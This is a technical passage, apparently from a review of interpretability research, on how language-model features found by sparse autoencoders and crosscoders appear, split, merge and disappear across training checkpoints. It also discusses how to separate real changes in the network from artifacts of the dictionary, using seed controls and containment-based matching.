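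A latent's indirect effect also depends on every layer after it. Suppose a latent adds the same vector to the activations at two checkpoints. If the output matrix turns that vector into a logit increase of 0.2 for "are" relative to "is" at the earlier checkpoint and 1.6 at the later one, the latent's effect has grown eightfold although the feature hasn't changed. The effect can therefore rise when the rest of the network learns to use a feature that was already there.

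### Comparing effects across checkpoints

To locate a latent in training, researchers had usually compared its decoder norms. For checkpoints $c_1$ and $c_2$, the relative decoder norm is

$$\mathrm{RelDec}_i=\frac{\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{c_2}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{c_1}\rVert+\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{c_2}\rVert}$$

It is 0 for a latent found only at $c_1$ and 1 for a latent found only at $c_2$. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) replaces the norms with the absolute indirect effects, averaged over the prompts of a task. With three checkpoints, it gives each one its share of the total:

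$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i=\frac{\left(|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}{}_i^{c_1}|,\;|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}{}_i^{c_2}|,\;|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}{}_i^{c_3}|\right)}{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}{}_i^{c_1}|+|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}{}_i^{c_2}|+|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}{}_i^{c_3}|}$$

For example, a latent with effects of 0.8, −0.4 and 2.0 has a total absolute effect of 3.2 and a RelIE of (0.25, 0.125, 0.625). The score doesn't show that the latent was harmful at the second checkpoint. Without a cut-off, a latent with effects ten times smaller would get the same score. But Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so effects of 0.08, −0.04 and 0.2 would give (0, 0, 1), and a latent of weak but lasting relevance would look specific to the last checkpoint.

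### Grammatical agreement in three models

The study covers three language models of about 1 billion parameters, and BLOOM is the multilingual one. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement across its checkpoints, along with the similarity of its middle-layer activations from one checkpoint to another. They chose four checkpoints per model, at points where these measures shifted and at the end of training:

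| Model | Checkpoints, in tokens of training | Agreement tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | English |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3,048 billion | English |
| BLOOM | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | six languages |

In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50 per cent (chance) to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so its four checkpoints are at roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. The reorganisation around step 1,000 falls between the second and third checkpoints.

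The crosscoders have 16,384 latents, cover two or three checkpoints at a time, and describe early checkpoints better than late ones. Replacing Pythia's activations with the reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoders therefore miss more of what the finished network uses, and the missing part is not attributed to any latent.

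To check RelIE, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut took the ten latents with the largest effects on each English test and removed them one by one. They then compared how much each removal hurt the two checkpoints with what the two scores predicted. These are the average rank correlations:

| Model | Pair of checkpoints | Relative decoder norm | RelIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million and 1 billion | 0.710 | 0.957 |
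| Pythia | 1 billion and 4 billion | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia | 4 billion and 286 billion | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo | 2 billion and 4 billion | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo | 4 billion and 33 billion | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo | 33 billion and 3,048 billion | 0.797 | 0.932 |

RelIE approximates the effect of this removal, so its high correlations mainly show that the approximation works. The decoder-norm column is more informative about presence and use. A feature's strength at a checkpoint is a fair guide to its importance there, though less so in some periods. On one test, where a second noun separates subject and verb, the correlation between Pythia's first two checkpoints was only 0.316. All these figures describe latents chosen for their large effects, and strength may be a worse guide for other latents.

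### From word endings to grammatical classes

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut labelled the most important latents by hand, without seeing the RelIE scores. In Pythia, the latents that mattered early mostly respond to particular words or endings, and broader classes came later:

| Latent | Fires on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1067 | the word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
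| 4897 | plurals in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 10523 | plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 11274 | compound nouns | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6746 | nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The full list for these three checkpoints has nine latents specific to the final checkpoint, and only three of them look like grammatical classes. Those three fire on prepositions, nouns formed from verbs, and plural nouns in technical writing. Of the other six, two fire on line breaks, three fire on names, and one has no clear interpretation. Still, the network kept changing which features it relied on long after its accuracy had levelled off, and the same happened in OLMo.

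In BLOOM, the important early latents were often specific to one language. One latent, for the main verb of an English sentence, had a RelIE of (0.78, 0.14, 0.07) at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. Another, for relative pronouns in five languages, including "that" and "que", had a RelIE of (0.35, 0.32, 0.32) at the same checkpoints. The ten most important latents for different languages overlapped much more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut take the greater overlap as a sign of shared grammar.

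The lists for English and French share at least seven latents that are specific to the final checkpoint. Two are annotated as firing on punctuation and brackets, and the other five have no interpretation. The two languages clearly come to depend on the same latents, but these may have little to do with grammar.

### Did latent 3852 vanish and return?

Latent 3852 in the Pythia crosscoder fires on "man", mostly as a singular noun but sometimes inside words such as "manned". Its RelIE is (0.52, 0.01, 0.46), so it mattered at 1 billion tokens, hardly mattered at 4 billion, and mattered again at 286 billion. In a plot of RelIE scores, it looks as if the feature disappeared and came back.

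It is more likely that the later layers stopped using this direction to choose the verb than that the network stopped representing "man". Xu and colleagues found features for single tokens even in untrained networks, and a model that has just learned agreement needs to tell "man" from "men". By 4 billion tokens the network had latents for plural nouns in general, which may have made a detector for one singular noun redundant for a while.

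Averaging could also produce the dip. The latent should favour a singular verb after both "The man" and "The sisters of the man", which is correct only in the first case. The study averages the effects over prompts before taking absolute values, so a latent that helps on some sentences and hurts on others can score near zero while affecting both.

The other crosscoders only partly support this. In the one for 1 and 4 billion tokens, a latent for words starting with "man" has a RelIE of 0.10, which confirms the loss of relevance. None of the labelled latents for 4 and 286 billion tokens fires on "man", so the evidence for the return comes only from the three-way crosscoder. Two other latents in that crosscoder, for "woman" and for line breaks, dip at the same checkpoint. Three unrelated features are unlikely to have disappeared and returned together, so the cause is probably how the network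 at 4 billion tokens solves the task, or how the crosscoder describes it.

The crosscoders are public, so anyone could look up the decoder norm of latent 3852 at 4 billion tokens. A high norm would mean the feature was still there and only its relevance had changed. A low norm would be harder to interpret, because the penalty can push a weak feature's norm to zero. Computing the indirect effect separately for each type of sentence would test the averaging explanation.

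### Features that take turns

Ge and colleagues asked the same question with 32 checkpoints instead of three. They used their 98,304-latent crosscoder on the middle layer of Pythia-160M and 1,000 sentences per task. Each sentence $x$, such as "The teachers near the desk", has a corrupted partner $\tilde x$ with the subject's number changed. The score $m$ is now the network's preference for the correct verb, and the attribution of a latent is

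$$\mathrm{attr}_i=\Delta f_i\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is the latent's activation on the original sentence minus its activation on the corrupted one, and the gradient is again an average over ten steps, this time between the two sentences. If a latent for plural nouns has activation 3 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and the average gradient is 0.5, its attribution is 1.5. A latent that fires equally on "near" in both sentences gets zero, however much the network depends on it. This makes the measure more selective than setting latents to zero, and may be why latents for punctuation and line breaks aren't among the main ones that Ge and colleagues report.

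Five latents stood out, listed here in order of appearance:

| Latent | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 18341 | plural nouns |
| 47045 | plural nouns, mainly as subjects |
| 68813 | compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk" |
| 50159 | the end of such a phrase |
| 69636 | the end of such a phrase, more accurately |

This order makes sense for the task. A network that recognises plural nouns can predict "are" after "The teachers", but after "The teachers near the desk" it must also detect that "desk" ends a phrase and is not the subject.

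Ge and colleagues then ranked the latents by their average attribution over all the checkpoints. Removing the top few tens of latents destroyed the network's performance, and keeping only those latents restored it, at checkpoints throughout training. The same number of randomly chosen latents had far less effect. Removing latents one at a time can miss a feature when another latent can do the same job, and removing them as a group avoids this problem. The restoration result covers only one layer and the choice between two forms of a verb, so it doesn't show that a few dozen latents hold everything the network needs to process the sentence.

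It also failed on a task where the network should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top latents hurt performance badly, but keeping only those latents didn't restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the latents separating the two names are only part of a longer computation, and the comparison between paired sentences finds only the parts that differ.

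Latents 68813, 50159 and 69636 were in turn the largest contributor during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes more generally that a capability can stay stable while its implementation changes, so an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another. But the last two latents mark nearly the same thing, and a crosscoder has to use a new latent when a feature's firing pattern becomes more precise. The change from 50159 to 69636 may therefore be one feature improving rather than one replacing another.

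## What counts as a birth, a split, a merge or a disappearance?

Latent 69636 either replaced latent 50159 or continued it, depending on how much a firing pattern can change before it counts as a new feature. Network scientists faced the same question about groups of people years earlier, and much of their answer also applies to features.

### Communities as a precedent

Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, followed communities in two social networks. One was a network of over 30,000 co-authors of physics articles across 142 months, and the other was a network of over 4 million customers of a mobile phone company across 52 weeks. A community is a group of people with many links to one another, and one person can belong to several. They named six events that can happen to a community: birth, death, growth, contraction, merging and splitting.

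Communities carry no labels from one month to the next, so Palla and colleagues had to match them. They pooled the links from two successive time steps and searched the joint network for communities. With their search method, every community from either step lies inside exactly one joint community. If a joint community held one community from each step, they matched the two. If it held more, they paired the communities in descending order of Jaccard overlap. For example, if groups of 30 and 10 people combine into a group of 40, the overlaps are 0.75 and 0.25, so the group of 30 keeps its identity and the group of 10 ends. The joint network still shows that both went into the new group.

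A latent's firing set is a group of tokens, much as a community is a group of people, and a token can activate several latents. Tokens are easier to follow than people because a researcher can run the same text through every checkpoint. But deciding which event has occurred still takes explicit rules. *Community Evolution* (Saganowski, Bródka and Kazienko, 2016) points out that Palla and colleagues gave no algorithm for telling their six events apart, and describes later methods that provide one.

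### Why one-to-one matching misses a split

Suppose a parent latent fires on 1,000 tokens at the earlier checkpoint. At the later one, child X fires on 600 tokens, of which 580 are the parent's, and child Y fires on 400, of which 390 are the parent's. A common score divides the number of shared tokens by the geometric mean of the two set sizes:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{|T_u\cap T_v|}{\sqrt{|T_u|\,|T_v|}}$$

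The parent scores 580/775, or about 0.75, with X and 390/632, or about 0.62, with Y. Both scores pass a threshold of 0.5, but a one-to-one matcher can pair the parent with only one child. It pairs the parent with X and leaves Y unmatched, so the record shows one survivor and one birth. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the one-child limit still applies.

Containment, the share of one latent's tokens on which the other also fires, makes the split visible:

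$$c(v,u)=\frac{|T_u\cap T_v|}{|T_v|}$$

The parent fires on 580 of the 600 tokens on which child X fires (97 per cent), and on 390 of the 400 on which child Y fires (98 per cent). If X and Y never fire on the same token, together they cover 970 of the parent's 1,000 tokens.

Symmetric scores get worse at detecting splits as the number of children grows. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that in a clean split, the parent's similarity to each child is the square root of that child's share of the parent's activity (measured by squared activations). Shares of 60 and 40 per cent give scores of 0.77 and 0.63, close to those above. A child with less than a quarter of the activity scores below 0.5 however clean the split. Five equal children score 0.45 each, so the record would show one death and five births instead of a split.

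Nearest-neighbour matching from the later checkpoint to the earlier one links both X and Y to the parent. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares layers of two language models, uses this kind of rule alongside one-to-one matching.

Even this rule gives each later latent a single parent, which can be too few. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes how the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" could share one "yellow" latent, with each attribute also using other latents. If a network had a separate latent for each attribute and reorganised them this way during training, the "yellow" latent would have three parents, and each parent would have several children. Recording this requires a graph in which any latent can have any number of parents and children.

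### The same problem with a merge

Inaba and colleagues found a rise in bilingual latents, which is a good test case. Suppose an English latent for "ritual" fires on 500 tokens and a Japanese one on 450. Later, a bilingual latent fires on 900 tokens, including 470 of the English latent's and 420 of the Japanese latent's. The bilingual latent scores 0.70 against the English latent and 0.66 against the Japanese one, so the matcher counts the English latent as surviving and the Japanese one as dead. But the bilingual latent fires on 94 per cent of the English latent's tokens and 93 per cent of the Japanese latent's, which points to a merge.

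If there had been no Japanese latent and the English latent had widened, about half of the bilingual latent's tokens would have belonged to no earlier latent. Containment can therefore distinguish a merge from a widening, which the share of bilingual latents could not. But the firing sets would be identical if both latents had vanished and the network had built a new bilingual feature from scratch, so containment can't distinguish that history from a merge.

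### Definitions and their thresholds

To build an overlap graph, a researcher takes the latents that are alive at two successive checkpoints and draws a link wherever containment in either direction is high enough. Each event is then a pattern of links:

| Event | Pattern in the graph | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | an earlier and a later latent each contain most of the other's tokens | containment |
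| Narrowing | a single later latent lies inside an earlier one and covers only part of it | containment, coverage |
| Widening | a later latent contains a single earlier one and many other tokens | containment, coverage |
| Split | several later latents lie inside one earlier latent, cover most of it together and share few tokens | containment, joint coverage, overlap between children |
| Merge | several earlier latents lie inside one later latent, cover most of it together and share few tokens | containment, joint coverage, overlap between parents |
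| Birth | a later latent overlaps with almost nothing at the earlier checkpoint | alive threshold, minimum overlap |
| Disappearance | an earlier latent overlaps with almost nothing at the later checkpoint | alive threshold, minimum overlap |

The coverage threshold matters because a latent that fires on ten of the parent's 1,000 tokens has a containment of 100 per cent but is no evidence of a split. Saganowski and colleagues describe a rule by Asur and colleagues that combines both requirements. Each child must have more than half its members in the parent, and the children together must satisfy

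$$\frac{|(X\cup Y)\cap P|}{\max\left(|X\cup Y|,\,|P|\right)}>\kappa$$

where Asur and colleagues suggest 30 or 50 per cent for $\kappa$. The example gives 970/1,000, well above either value. The rule suits communities that share no members, but firing sets can overlap. Two near-copies of the parent would also pass it, although nothing had split, so latents need a limit on the overlap between children as well.

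The order of the steps matters too. If X already existed as a narrow latent at the earlier checkpoint, alongside the parent, the link from the parent to X would look like part of a split even if neither latent had changed. A researcher can avoid this by identifying continuations first, then searching for splits and merges among the remaining latents.

Broad latents cause a different error. A latent that fires on 40 per cent of all tokens will, by chance, fire on about 40 per cent of any unrelated latent's tokens. Dividing containment by the broad latent's firing rate corrects for this. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, the parent fires on 5 per cent, so X's containment of 97 per cent is about 19 times the level expected by chance.

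Stecher and colleagues require a ratio above 2 when they link latents between layers, but their printed formula divides by the firing rates of both latents. Two unrelated latents therefore score 1 divided by the firing rate of the one that fires less often, and this score exceeds 2 whenever that latent fires on less than half the tokens. The requirement removes almost no links, so the filtering depends on their other tests. These are a containment cut-off set to allow at most ten links by chance, and a check that each link survives in 80 per cent of random resamples.

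The minimum overlap determines how doubtful cases are classified. In Group Evolution Discovery, another method that Saganowski and colleagues describe, a group counts as dissolved only if its overlap with every later group is below 10 per cent in both directions. Growing, splitting and the other links need a much higher overlap, 70 per cent in their example, so a group whose best overlap is 40 per cent gets no label. Using two thresholds seems better than a single cut-off for latents too, because it keeps weak matches out of the death count. With a single cut-off at a correlation of 0.5, a latent whose best counterpart scores 0.49 is counted as dead.

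The definitions must also cover groups that disappear and return. Saganowski and colleagues count such a group as one that dissolved and another that formed. *Modularity-based approach for tracking communities in dynamic social networks* (2023) counts a birth only if the group shares no members with any earlier group. The second rule is attractive for features, since a dictionary can easily miss a feature at one checkpoint and find it again at the next. But with 32 checkpoints it requires 496 comparisons instead of 31, and it needs a high overlap threshold, because a single shared token is weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature.

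### The same events in a crosscoder and a warm-started series

In a crosscoder, a birth occurs when a latent's decoder norm rises above a threshold, and a disappearance occurs when the norm falls below it. The threshold can't be zero in the version by Ge and colleagues, because their gate leaves small positive norms even on latents that are inactive at a checkpoint.

A crosscoder can describe a split in two ways. The broad latent's norm may fall while the norms of two narrower latents rise. Or the two narrow latents may have high norms throughout, with decoder vectors that point in nearly the same direction early in training and in different directions later. In that case no norm crosses a threshold, so a researcher who looks only at norms will miss the split, which shows in the angle between the two decoder vectors. A merge is the same pattern in reverse.

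Ge and colleagues also use "splitting" for the three repeated-text latents that took over from one another during training. By the definitions above, that is a succession and not a split, because their active periods don't overlap. A researcher could rejoin the three into one lineage by comparing their firing sets and active periods.

In a warm-started series every latent number has exactly one successor, so a split can't appear under a single number. If a feature splits into X and Y, the parent's number would narrow to X, while Y would appear under a number that previously held noise or another meaning. Xu and colleagues would call Y's history grouping if the number had held noise, and shifting if it had held another meaning. In a merge, the English latent's number might widen while the Japanese latent's number came to represent something else. Shifting can therefore combine one feature's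 disappearance with another's birth. An overlap graph between all the latents of two successive dictionaries would separate these cases.

### The five events of Stecher and colleagues

Stecher and colleagues have the most detailed set of event rules for features in training. They adapt a scheme that Stecher had developed for networks with labelled data. In place of labels they use containment, and they sort latents into tiers by how many others each one contains. A root contains at least ten, a mid fewer than ten but at least one, and a leaf none. They match latents one to one between checkpoints and then assign these events:

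| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
| Assembly | the latent is active at the later checkpoint and has no match at the earlier one |
| Decay | the latent is active at the earlier checkpoint and has no match at the later one |
| Task-general | a matched latent gains containment and ends as a root |
| Abstraction | a matched latent gains containment and ends as a mid |
| Differentiation | a matched latent loses containment and ends as a leaf |

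Matched latents that meet none of these conditions get no label. The paper uses "Containment Index" for both the fraction $c$ and the number that defines the tiers. The tier limits make sense only for a count, since $c$ can't reach ten.

For a gain, the change must be at least half a standard deviation above the average change in randomly shuffled data. This is a low bar, because about 31 per cent of the shuffled changes would pass it if they follow a normal distribution. The full rules also include latents "born" in a tier, with a correlation below 0.2 to anything earlier, but they require these latents to have a match, which needs a correlation of 0.5. No latent can meet both conditions as written. If the paper counts these latents anyway, they are both births and broadening events.

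A latent's tier depends on the other latents in the dictionary. If a root fires on the same tokens at both checkpoints but the narrower latents inside it disappear, it becomes a leaf, and the change counts as a differentiation. So a differentiation doesn't necessarily mean the latent's own firing pattern narrowed.

The taxonomy has no event for a split or a merge. Suppose the parent in the earlier example contains twelve narrower latents, seven of which end up inside X and five inside Y. The matcher pairs the parent with X, a drop from root to mid. This drop gets no label, because a differentiation has to end at a leaf and an abstraction requires a gain. Y counts as an assembly, so the whole split is recorded as one birth.

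The published totals also count tokens instead of latents. The birth of one latent that fires on 1,000 tokens adds as much to the total as the births of ten latents that fire on 100 tokens each. A fall in the total can therefore mean that fewer latents were born or that the new ones fire on fewer tokens.

### What the alive threshold does

Suppose a latent fires on 120 of the 20,000 tokens that Stecher and colleagues use (0.6 per cent), and at a later checkpoint fires on only 80 of those 120 (0.4 per cent). If it fires with equal strength on each token, the two versions have a correlation of about 0.82, far above the 0.5 required for a match. But the later version falls below their alive threshold of 0.5 per cent, so they would count the change as a death.

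A minimum firing rate for counting latents as alive distorts the record of splits most. If the minimum is 0.5 per cent of tokens, a parent that fires on less than 1 per cent can't divide evenly into two children that both count as alive. If a latent that fires on 240 tokens splits into three equal parts, each part fires on 80 tokens, too few to count as alive, and the record shows one death and no births.

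The threshold can also cause a gradual rise in firing to be counted as a birth. About a third of the long-lasting latents that Stecher and colleagues found at step 1,000 already fired on between 0.1 and 1 per cent of tokens before training. Those that fired on less than 0.5 per cent in the untrained network count as born by step 1,000, although they had only come to fire on more tokens.

At the final checkpoint, only 908 of the 49,152 latents for layer 2 of Pythia-160M, under 2 per cent, passed the test and counted as alive. The births and deaths describe this small, frequently firing group. Two thresholds would be a simple improvement, such as 0.5 per cent for a latent to enter the record and 0.25 per cent for it to leave. The latent that narrowed to 0.4 per cent would then stay in the record, and the change would count as a narrowing.

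### Uneven gaps between checkpoints

A comparison of two checkpoints shows only the net change between them. If the checkpoints are at steps 40,000 and 80,000, a feature that forms at step 41,000 and disappears at step 79,000 is in neither. A latent that splits and merges again in that interval appears unchanged.

The checkpoints that Stecher and colleagues use are at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, so the gaps range from 1,000 to 40,000 steps. Longer gaps miss more short-lived features. Suppose $b$ features form per step and each has a constant chance of vanishing, with an average life of $L$ steps. The number born during a gap of $\Delta$ steps and still present at its end is

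$$N=bL\left(1-e^{-\Delta/L}\right)$$

If 10 features form every 1,000 training steps and last 5,000 steps on average, comparing checkpoints 1,000 steps apart shows about 9 births. Comparing checkpoints 40,000 steps apart shows about 50, although 400 features formed, because most disappeared before the second checkpoint. Dividing by the gap gives 9 births per 1,000 steps in the first case and 1.25 in the second, so the birth rate seems to fall sevenfold even though it hasn't changed.

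Matching errors distort the rates in the same direction. If every comparison produces 100 false births regardless of the gap, they add 100 births per 1,000 steps over the short gap but only 2.5 over the long one, which alone would look like a fortyfold fall in the birth rate.

Stecher and colleagues report that features formed and died about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Both distortions probably inflate that figure, but the slowdown is more credible. For Pythia-160M, their token-level count of births fell from 1,288,000 in the first 1,000 steps to 154,000 in the next 9,000. At a constant birth rate, the count should be higher over a longer gap, so unseen short-lived features can't explain the drop. Broader latents or less reliable matching in the first gap could explain part of it.

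A fairer comparison would use gaps of equal length. Training one more dictionary per layer at step 41,000 would give a gap of 1,000 steps to compare with the first.

### Which events have researchers counted?

Births and disappearances have the most data. Stecher and colleagues count them over the alive latents of two Pythia models, and Ge and colleagues use decoder norms to date them. Xu and colleagues report the shares of maintaining, grouping and shifting. The only data on widening and narrowing are the tier changes, which also depend on other latents.

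None of these studies counts splits or merges across a dictionary. The evidence for them is individual cases, such as the latent for "firm" that kept only the company sense. The result about splits in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* applies to an idealised model, and the paper's experiments compare dictionaries trained on the same network with different random seeds. The dictionaries that Stecher and colleagues trained would be enough for a first count, since testing for containment requires only the firing sets. But the count would need a same-checkpoint control, because two dictionaries for an unchanged network can divide the same feature differently.

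## Which recorded changes belong to the network and which to the dictionary?

Suppose a researcher trains two dictionaries on the same checkpoint from different random starting weights, then matches their features as if the dictionaries came from two checkpoints. Every birth, split or disappearance recorded is false, because the network did not change. This comparison is the same-checkpoint control. Published match rates suggest that false events are common.

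### Disagreement between random seeds

Paulo and Belrose could match 42 per cent of latents for Pythia-160M, but for one layer of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, two seeds shared only 30 per cent of 131,000 latents. Anyone who mistook the two seeds' dictionaries for those of successive checkpoints would record that 70 per cent of the features had died and as many new ones had been born.

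Training more dictionaries reduces the disagreement slowly. With nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these had clear explanations, so we can't dismiss them as noise. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were wider or had more active latents per token, and more when they were trained for longer.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents for one layer of GPT-2, and estimates how often each latent reappears in the others with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average reappearance rate was about 75 per cent. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42 per cent is probably lower partly because they also require the encoder rows to agree. About 52 per cent of latents, called stable, reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the dictionaries, while about 10 per cent,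 called unstable, reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off near 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens.

As a group, however, unstable latents span nearly the same subspace in every dictionary, and dictionaries trained from different seeds divide it up differently. Suppose one dictionary covers a plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another covers it with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The highest cosine between latents from different dictionaries is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects every match even though both dictionaries cover the same plane. Between checkpoints, this would look like three deaths and three births. A researcher can check for it by testing whether the lost and new latents span the same subspace.

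The unstable latents also matter less. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for their lower firing rate, still did less damage to the reconstruction and the network's predictions. An alive threshold therefore removes many unreliable latents, but it also removes rare features.

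The type of autoencoder also affects how stable the latents are. In a dictionary trained with an L1 penalty and 62 active latents per token, only 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for a top-k dictionary with 64 active latents. The less accurate dictionary could still be the better choice for tracing features. A warm start also avoids much of the disagreement between seeds, but a latent's number may be reused for a different feature.

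Researchers also differ in how they summarise agreement. *Position* (2025) argues that interpretability research should prioritise consistent features, and proposes a mean correlation coefficient between two whole dictionaries, which approaches 1 as they converge. This average needs no threshold, but it can hide the distribution. An average of 0.75 could mean that every latent has a similarity of 0.75, or that half have 1 and half have 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, every latent matches in the first case, but only half do in the second. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average together with two match rates, which is more informative.

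A high decoder cosine also doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same thing in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs reach a high cosine and how many pass a test of their effect on the output. In DINOv2, an image model, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so a control at one layer may be a poor guide to another.

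### From match rates to survival rates

Suppose that 70 per cent of latents match between two dictionaries for the same checkpoint, and 60 per cent match between dictionaries for two different checkpoints. Because 30 per cent fail to match even when the network is unchanged, the researcher can't conclude that 40 per cent of the features disappeared between checkpoints.

Let $s$ be the share of features that persist, and $q$ the chance that the procedure finds the counterpart of a feature that did persist. If matching failures are independent of whether a feature persists, and no feature that disappeared gets a match by mistake, the observed match rate is

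$$m = s\,q$$

The control gives $q = 0.7$, so $s = 0.6/0.7$, or about 86 per cent. Of every 100 latents at the earlier checkpoint:

| What happened to the feature | What the record shows | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| It persisted, and matching found it | survival | 60 |
| It persisted, and matching missed it | death | 26 |
| It disappeared | death | 14 |

Nearly two-thirds of the recorded deaths are false. If the match rate across checkpoints had also been 70 per cent, the comparison would have given no evidence that any feature had disappeared.

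The independence assumption is doubtful because the latents that fail to match in the control tend to be rare, and training may also tend to discard rare features. Without the assumption, the two match rates only bound the survival rate. The 60 matched latents persisted, and anywhere from none to all of the 30 or so that matching would miss in any case may have persisted too, so the survival rate is between 60 and 90 per cent. Grouping latents by firing rate and computing $m/q$ within each group would narrow this range, since the assumption is more plausible for latents that fire about equally often.

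False matches change the estimate less. If 5 per cent of the features that disappeared still have a match above the threshold, the equation becomes $0.6 = 0.7s + 0.05(1-s)$, and the survival rate is 85 per cent.

The control also has to be run at both checkpoints, because reproducibility can change during training. If the match rate across checkpoints is 40 per cent, and the control gives 50 per cent at the earlier checkpoint and 80 per cent at the later one, the estimated survival rate is 80 per cent using the earlier control and 50 per cent using the later one. The later control is the more natural choice for deaths, since the question is whether the later dictionary would contain a feature that the network still has. However, it was measured on the later network's features, and a feature from the earlier network may be harder to recover. Reporting both estimates is safer.

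Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They think this probably explains much of another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers. A shared seed could raise match rates between checkpoints in the same way. But if the control trains twice on one checkpoint with the same seed and the same data, it will produce the same dictionary both times, and the match will be perfect. The simplest solution is to use a different seed for every dictionary in the study.

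Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and the number of long-lasting latents varied by no more than 12 per cent. But two dictionaries can each contain about 50 such latents without containing the same ones, so the control has to match the latents themselves.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Dictionaries trained from different seeds can agree and still be wrong, because they can distort the network in the same way. A distortion that depends on the network's activations can start or stop partway through training. Researchers could easily mistake three of these distortions for events in the network.

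Feature splitting is the most familiar change that comes from the dictionary. In an example discussed in Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (2026), a small dictionary has one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger dictionary for the same network has separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Dorrell shows that widening an idealised dictionary keeps refining the categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent, so there is no natural width at which splitting would end.

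The number of latents a fixed-width dictionary uses for a feature depends on what else it has to describe, so a feature can split or merge between checkpoints because the network's other features changed. Suppose the dictionary has four latents, and the early network represents base64 and three unrelated features. Later the network stops representing two of those three. This frees two latents, and the dictionary can lower its loss by using them to divide base64 into digits, letters and other characters. The record then shows base64 splitting into three, even if the network distinguished digits from letters all along. If the network later forms two new features, the three base64 latents may merge again.

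Absorption is harder to notice because it removes tokens from a broad latent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) gives the standard example, credited to Chanin and colleagues. A network represents "animal" and "dog", and "animal" is present whenever "dog" is. The autoencoder learns a latent for dogs, but its "animal" latent covers only animals other than dogs.

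The sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary whose "animal" latent stays inactive on tokens about dogs. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present with strength 1 on such a token. Two separate latents reconstruct the token with activations of 1 and 1, so the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. A single "dog" latent whose direction lies halfway between the two needs an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$, and the "animal" latent can stay inactive. Dorrell derives a general version of this result, that in an optimal dictionary no latent fires only while another latent is active.

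Suppose that early in training, the network represents "animal" with strength 1 on tokens about dogs, but "dog" with strength only 0.1. Ignoring "dog" adds a squared error of 0.01 on those tokens, too little to justify using one of a limited number of latents, so the dictionary has only an "animal" latent that fires on all animals. Later the strength of "dog" grows to 1 and the dictionary assigns it a latent. That latent absorbs the "animal" component, so the "animal" latent stops firing on dogs. Judged by firing patterns, the broad latent has divided into "animals other than dogs" and "dogs", which satisfies the definition of a split. In the network, the "dog" feature grew stronger and the "animal" feature did not change.

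A researcher can test directly whether the network or the dictionary changed by projecting the activations on tokens about dogs onto the original "animal" direction, or by training a linear probe to recognise animals and checking whether it still works on dogs. In the example the projection is 1 at both checkpoints, so the narrowing belongs to the dictionary. Xu and colleagues saw a latent for "firm" lose the "hold firm" sense, and that latent would be a good candidate for the same test.

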